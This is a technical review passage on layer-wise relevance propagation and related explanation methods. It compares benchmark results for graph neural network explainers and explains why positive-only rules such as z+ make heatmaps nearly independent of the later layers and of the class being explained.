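Two recent benchmarks give conflicting results on how good LRP is. In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) set a network's weights by hand so that each node takes the majority label of its neighbors. They count a link as important if it belongs to a minimal set of links whose removal would change the prediction. If a node has three neighbors labeled red and two labeled blue, removing any one of the red links produces a tie, so all three red links are important and the blue ones are not.

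On a large citation network, LRP identified the important links best, scoring 97.5 out of 100, compared with 95.3 for GNNExplainer and 92.1 for integrated gradients. On two smaller citation networks, all three scored about 99. LRP did worse on dense random graphs, where many of its scores shrank toward zero. Multiplying the neural network's weights by a constant below 1 reduced the problem without changing any classification.

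The methods also shared the common mistake of giving relevance to a link whose message went no further. If node C sends a message to B but B has no influence on A, the link from C to B cannot matter to the prediction for A. Correcting such scores afterward raised LRP's result on the large network to 99.2. The benchmark did not include GNN-LRP, which should largely avoid this mistake because a walk gets no relevance if any of its steps passes none back.

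*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on trained networks, using about two million explanations. The researchers removed links, or replaced features with those of a typical node from another class, in the order each explanation ranked them. They then counted how often this lowered the output more than a random order did. Chance would give a score of about 0.5. LRP scored lower than gradient × input in every category. On node classification, LRP scored 0.87 for features and 0.75 for links, against 0.94 and 0.86 for gradient × input. On link classification, it scored 0.60 for features, against 0.87.

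The benchmark used two network designs, the GCN and the graph attention network. In the GCN, LRP-0 would match gradient × input if ReLUs were the only nonlinear steps. The gap must therefore come from a different rule, from implementation details or from the graph attention network. The benchmark required every method to score both features and links, handle all the tasks and have an open-source license, so it excluded GNN-LRP.

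Larger benchmarks for molecules do not include LRP. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) provides 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with known rules, such as detecting phosphorus or counting rings. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 hand-built networks, each of which detects one chemical pattern. These networks multiply three signals to form every message, so LRP would need a rule for products before it could be tested on them.

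### Graphs unlike the training data

Deleting nodes, like deleting words, can create inputs unlike those the model was trained on. For example, removing an atom from a ring leaves a fragment that may not be a possible molecule.

Although this problem affects every method in a comparison and random removal gives a baseline, some methods may be affected more than others. A method could score well by finding the nodes whose removal makes the network's output least reliable. The removal task of Schnake and colleagues is less exposed because it rewards removing nodes without changing the output. Their adding task is more exposed because it starts with graphs of one or two nodes.

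*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) also tests explanations by retraining. It trains one network on only the parts of the graphs that the explanations selected, and another on what remains after removing them. If the explanations contain the evidence, the first network should still predict well and the second should not. Both networks are trained on incomplete graphs, so neither is tested on an unfamiliar kind of input. But the second may learn to use clues that the original network ignored, and the result would then reflect the data more than the original network.

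Hand-built networks avoid the problem because they apply the same rule to every graph. In *WOMBAT*, setting an atom's features to zero has exactly the same effect as removing the atom.

### Patterns the network may not use

A benchmark with a planted pattern assumes that the network relies on that pattern, but it may not. If one class contains houses and the other contains cycles, a network can classify every graph correctly by detecting only houses. An explanation that gives no relevance to a cycle would then be scored as wrong even though it describes the network correctly. Proszewska and colleagues point out a similar problem in real data. In MUTAG, a popular set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, the labels may depend on more than the chemical groups that benchmarks treat as the correct explanation.

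On the needle graphs of Higgins and colleagues, the score of LRP-ε depended heavily on the network being explained. The rule assigned 65% of relevance to the right node when the network was perfectly accurate, but only 16% in the comparison of rules, where the network was 80% accurate. The less accurate network probably relied more on the other nodes, in which case the lower score is not a failure of LRP.

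High accuracy on difficult examples makes it more likely that a network uses the intended pattern, but only building the network by hand makes this certain. Matuszek and colleagues tested their hand-built networks on millions of molecules, including many that nearly matched the pattern, and found no errors. GNNExplainer did little better than chance on most of these networks, so shortcuts in the model cannot explain its poor results.

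Hand-built networks, however, may not resemble trained ones. Matuszek and colleagues built two networks that detect the same pattern and make the same predictions. Integrated gradients explained one perfectly but spread relevance to irrelevant atoms in the other, which passed along redundant messages. The researchers warn against using their benchmark to rank methods, since it shows that a failure can happen but not how often in practice.

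Artificial tasks can also be too easy. Tortorella (2025) argues that generated graphs lead researchers to overestimate explanation methods, and that there are so few benchmarks with realistic graphs that a method can score best by chance. The paper proposes constructing known explanations automatically from existing collections of real graphs.

### Tests that favor subgraph scores

The test of Schnake and colleagues measures how much output a group of nodes produces without the others. GNN-LRP can estimate this by adding up the relevance of the walks inside the group, and in a network without biases the estimate can be exact, as it was for A and B. When a method scores nodes instead, each score includes what the node contributed through nodes outside the group. The test therefore favors methods that score walks or links.

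This advantage is partly deserved, because the additional detail is useful if an explanation is meant to predict what happens when parts of a graph are missing. The format also doesn't determine the result, since GNN-GI scores walks too but did worse than LRP scores for single nodes in six of the ten comparisons where the rules differ.

A fairer comparison of nodes and walks would use a test that doesn't depend on removing groups of nodes. The simulated epidemics come closer to such a test because the true chain of infection is known, though a network could still have predicted the infection from other clues. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson's hand-built network would remove that doubt. Adding GNN-LRP to their benchmark would show whether walks identify the important links better than ordinary LRP does.

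## Why some rules ignore the later layers

The z+ rule gives smooth heatmaps because it follows only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that, in deep networks, these heatmaps hardly depend on the later layers, although those layers decide between the classes. In one example, they made two heatmaps of the same picture with VGG-16, one for the class Persian cat and one for King Charles spaniel. After they rescaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was only 0.000371.

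### A chain of non-negative matrices

For a given input, a propagation rule defines a matrix of shares for each layer. Each column lists the share of one upper neuron's relevance that each lower neuron receives. To pass relevance through several layers, we multiply it by one matrix after another. Under the z+ rule, no share is negative, and each column adds up to 1 if no bias is positive.

Suppose one upper neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first of two lower neurons and 0.3 to the second, while another upper neuron passes 0.4 and 0.6. If every layer has this same matrix of shares, we can compare starting with all the relevance on the first neuron to starting with all of it on the second.

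| Layers passed | Start on first neuron | Start on second neuron | Difference per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.002 |

Each layer outputs a weighted average of the two columns, which multiplies the difference between the two starting points by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Over many layers, both starting points therefore approach the same pattern of about 0.571 and 0.429.

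The product of the matrices therefore approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one column. Such a matrix turns any starting vector into the same pattern, and only the pattern's size and sign can vary. The layers near the input determine the pattern, and all the later layers together only multiply it by a single number. Rescaling a heatmap for display usually removes that number.

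Negative shares can prevent this. With columns of (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which also each add up to 1, the difference doubles at every layer and reaches 32 after five. But a few negative shares may not be enough. With columns of (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the difference still shrinks by a tenth at every layer.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under these conditions:

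- the matrices do not grow in size without limit
- the matrices themselves approach a limit
- no matrix has a column of zeros, and neither does the limit
- no two columns of the limit are orthogonal

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal exactly when the two upper neurons pass relevance to entirely different lower neurons. If every upper neuron had its own lower neuron, relevance from different upper neurons would never mix.

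A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't determine how close the product of its matrices comes to rank one. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, their columns all pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error, even when half the entries were zero. Convolutional layers should converge more slowly across a whole image because each one mixes only neighboring positions.

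### Measurements on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested LRP and related methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers. ResNet-50 is a deeper image classifier with skip connections, which carry signals past groups of layers. They used 200 images and three tests:

1. They explained the score of the correct class and that of a random class, then compared the heatmaps.
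2. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after.
3. They kept the trained network but started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors, then measured how closely the results aligned at each lower layer.

For the first two tests, the researchers measured image similarity with structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored close to 1 when the class changed, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The second test separated the same two groups. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z+ heatmap, so they also compared the original with the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity.

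The third test is the most direct because it changes nothing in the network. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and usually near 0 for two random vectors with many entries. For every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the similarity reached at least 0.99. For the z+ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in the small network.

LRP-α2β1 also converged, although it passes back some negative relevance. LRP-α5β4, which gives negative contributions more influence, converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier heatmaps. It still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

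DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights let each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their view that negative relevance prevents convergence.

### Subtracting what the classes share

Gu, Yang and Tresp had already noticed the problem in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They applied the z+ rule to three image classifiers and got almost identical heatmaps for the three most likely classes and for a random mixture of ten others. In pictures with both zebras and elephants, the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

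Sixt and colleagues reject an earlier explanation, which was that the ReLUs and max-pooling layers let relevance reach the same set of neurons whichever class we explain. LRP-0 passes relevance through the same active neurons and pooling choices, yet its heatmaps change with the class.

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which computes one heatmap for the target class and another for its opposite, then subtracts the second from the first. To represent the opposite, they either spread the class's score over all the other classes or reverse the signs of the class's weights in the last layer. They then set negative differences to zero. The resulting heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each covered only the named animal.

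In another test, they covered a small patch around the most relevant pixel and measured how far the class's activation fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

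Contrastive LRP improves on the z+ rule, but only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation performs best. Guided backpropagation passes back the gradient but replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU. It was also among the methods that converged in the tests of Sixt and colleagues, so a heatmap can identify an important pixel without depending much on the later layers.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction leaves the convergence unchanged. In our example with two neurons, the contrast after five layers is only 0.002, although rescaling can make the heatmap look as strong as any other. The zebra pictures show that this small contrast can still contain useful information about the class, but it shrinks with every further layer of positive shares.

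### Different rules for different layers

Another remedy is to use LRP-0 in the dense layers at the top of an image classifier and the z+ rule or another α–β rule only in the convolutional layers. The dense layers cause the fastest convergence because they mix information from the whole image, so changing their rule removes that source. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the heatmaps then changed with the class.

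The z+ rule still determines much of the heatmap's detail. If the last convolutional layer has eight by eight positions, the dense layers can brighten or darken each of the 64 corresponding areas, but they cannot change the detail within an area. Sixt and colleagues saw this on VGG-16, where randomizing weights rescaled parts of the heatmap without changing its fine structure.

On ResNet-50, the mixed rules did not prevent convergence across the whole image. The network averages over all positions just before its only dense layer, so every position receives the same starting relevance. The last convolutional layers have only 7×7 positions, so a few 3×3 filters are enough to mix them all.

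### A benchmark with known objects

The inventors of LRP and their colleagues have defended it by citing its good results in tests. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For simple questions, only one of the three to ten objects in a scene matters, so a good explanation should place most of its relevance on that object.

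The z+ rule, with a special rule for the pixels, placed 85% of relevance on the right object on average. Integrated gradients placed 71% there, guided backpropagation 58% and gradient × input 43%. LRP-ε did very poorly when used in every layer. The researchers chose the best variant of each method using these same questions, which may have inflated the results, but the z+ rule also scored highest on more complex questions.

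Arras and colleagues suggest that convergence may be a serious problem only in very deep networks. Their network had 12 layers, and they found no sign that convergence made explanations worse than those of gradient-based methods. But the z+ rule converged almost perfectly in Sixt and colleagues' six-layer network, so depth alone cannot explain the disagreement.

Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same design to 93.47% accuracy, close to the original 93.3%, and compared 1,000 explanations. The heatmap did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", but it highlighted different objects when they changed the question.

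They trace this to where the question enters the network. An LSTM converts the question into a vector, which the network attaches to every pair of image positions after the convolutional layers. The question changes the activations in the layers that follow, and the z+ shares depend on those activations. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object even if it is almost independent of the final choice between answers.

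The benchmark and the convergence result are compatible because the benchmark tests whether a heatmap highlights what the question asks about, and the z+ rule passes that test. The benchmark does not test whether the heatmap explains why the network chose "sphere" rather than "cube". Sixt and Landgraf argue that the explanation would stay the same if someone retrained only the last layers to give different answers.

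Arras and colleagues also give a reason to expect similar heatmaps for different classes in ordinary image classification. A classifier detects all the important features in an image before its last layer weighs them for each class, so the same parts of the image can matter to several classes. Similar heatmaps are reasonable when the same features count for one class and against another. But the z+ rule cannot show that difference in sign, and the argument doesn't explain why a heatmap for "zebra" should highlight an elephant as strongly as one for "African elephant".

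For some uses, the later layers may matter little. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

### Is randomizing weights a fair test?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped invent LRP, question the second of the three tests. They start from a conflict between tests. LRP variants and guided backpropagation did worse than gradient-based methods when the researchers randomized weights, but clearly better when they blurred the most relevant parts of images and measured the effect on the prediction.

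They give two reasons why randomization tests can favor poor explanations. The first is that two unrelated noisy heatmaps have a structural similarity near zero, so a method that produced random scores would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient-based methods in this test.

The second reason is that randomizing the later layers leaves much of the network's behavior in place. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, so the patch's relevance should stay low. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If two neurons have activations of 10 and 1 and we draw their weights from the same normal distribution, the weaker neuron makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomized layer. Binder and colleagues randomized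 one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should not have changed completely.

Other researchers have found that the result depends on how one runs the test. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients failed when the test used absolute scores but passed when it kept the signs. They also cite work in which the outcome changed with the model and the task.

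These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept randomization as a yes-or-no check of whether an explanation responds to the weights. Their criticism also mostly doesn't apply to the third test of Sixt and colleagues, because that test uses the trained network and changes only the starting relevance. A similarity of 0.999999 in that test shows that the starting relevance has almost no effect on the pattern, though a low similarity could also come from noise and so wouldn't show that an explanation is good.

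### Recurrent networks

An unrolled recurrent network is a long chain of matrices, with at least one step for each element of the sequence. Sixt and colleagues expect rules with only positive shares to converge in recurrent networks too, but they did not measure this and said that LSTMs and GRUs might behave differently.

If relevance did converge in a sentence classifier, the relative relevance of the words read first would be nearly the same whichever class we explained. The words read last could still receive different relevance for different classes, because few matrices lie between them and the output. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental result.

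The LSTM's memory could slow this convergence. If each cell mostly keeps its own content, its relevance passes mainly to the same cell at the previous time step and mixes little with that of other cells. Suppose two cells each pass 0.99 of their relevance to themselves and 0.01 to the other. The difference between two starting points then shrinks by only 2% per step, and about two thirds of it remains after 20 steps. With the earlier shares of 0.7, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, almost nothing would remain. If the cells never mix, the columns are orthogonal, so the theorem does not apply.

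At least two papers from 2017 applied modified backward rules to recurrent networks. Sixt and colleagues knew only of the signal-take-all paper. The other, *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* by Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, passed relevance through an unrolled LSTM using a form of the z+ rule. Its networks recognized actions in videos or captioned the videos. Because the rule requires non-negative activations, Bargal and colleagues replaced the LSTM's tanh functions with ReLUs, which gave similar accuracy.

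Bargal and colleagues tested both the plain rule and a contrastive version, which subtracts a second map made with reversed weights in the output layer. On about 3,000 videos, the plain version put its highest score on the person performing the action in 61.5% of frames, compared with 39.1% for the contrastive version. They explain that a person appears in every action, so the contrastive version highlights what is unique to each one, such as the waves in surfing or the hoop in basketball.

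This result shows how a location test can miss convergence, although it does not measure convergence itself. A map that highlighted the person regardless of the action would score well, because the correct region contains a person in every class.

The theorem does not cover LRP-ε, the usual rule for the weighted sums in an LSTM, because the shares of relevance it assigns can be negative. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the signal-take-all explanations in the earlier tests converge. The image classifiers in which LRP-0 did not converge used ReLUs, which made LRP-0 equivalent to gradient × input. This equivalence fails in an LSTM, so those results may not carry over. Repeating the third test on a trained LSTM would show directly whether the explanations converge there.

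### Graph networks with a large γ

GNN-LRP usually relies on LRP-γ, which approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. To see how γ and depth could combine, suppose every layer has three neurons with equal activations. Each upper neuron has weights of 2, 1 and −1 to the three lower neurons, arranged so that each lower neuron receives each weight once. Two starting relevance vectors have the same total and differ by a vector of length 1. The table shows how much of that length remains.

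| Rule | Shares | After 3 layers | After 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 2.32 | 7.09 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.8, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 3 | 0.73, 0.36, −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| z+ | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

In this example, even γ = 1 shrinks the difference, although some shares are still negative. Trained networks have other weights, so the numbers only illustrate the tendency, but a large γ seems to do limited harm in a shallow network. The movie-review GCN of Schnake and colleagues used γ = 3 but had only two layers, and half the difference in this example would remain after two layers. A GIN can have several dense layers inside each graph layer, so its chain can be longer than its number of graph layers.

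The graph probably slows convergence, as positions do in an image. Relevance moves only between linked nodes, so it can settle into a fixed pattern within a neighborhood before it does so across the whole graph. In a deep network on a densely linked graph, we expect the choice of class to affect the heatmap much less.

Walk scores do not prevent this problem, because GNN-LRP multiplies the same kinds of shares along each walk. If the matrices along the lower part of a walk are close to rank one, the class can change the total relevance that reaches a node, but not how the node divides it among the walks below. In the networks that Xiong and colleagues searched for relevant walks, neurons in the same node divided their relevance in similar proportions, which suggests that the walks are less informative about the particular class. Both conclusions about walks are inferences, since neither Sixt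 and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues tested how walk scores change with the class.

Some tests on graph networks compare classes, but with other methods. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measures contrastivity, which is how much the highlighted atoms differ between classes. Grad-CAM, which scores nodes from the last graph layer, did best. Contrastive excitation backpropagation came second but had low fidelity, meaning the prediction depended relatively little on the atoms it highlighted. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) also compares contrastive excitation backpropagation with other methods. Measuring the contrastivity of GNN-LRP at several values of γ would show whether larger values make the explanations of different classes more alike.
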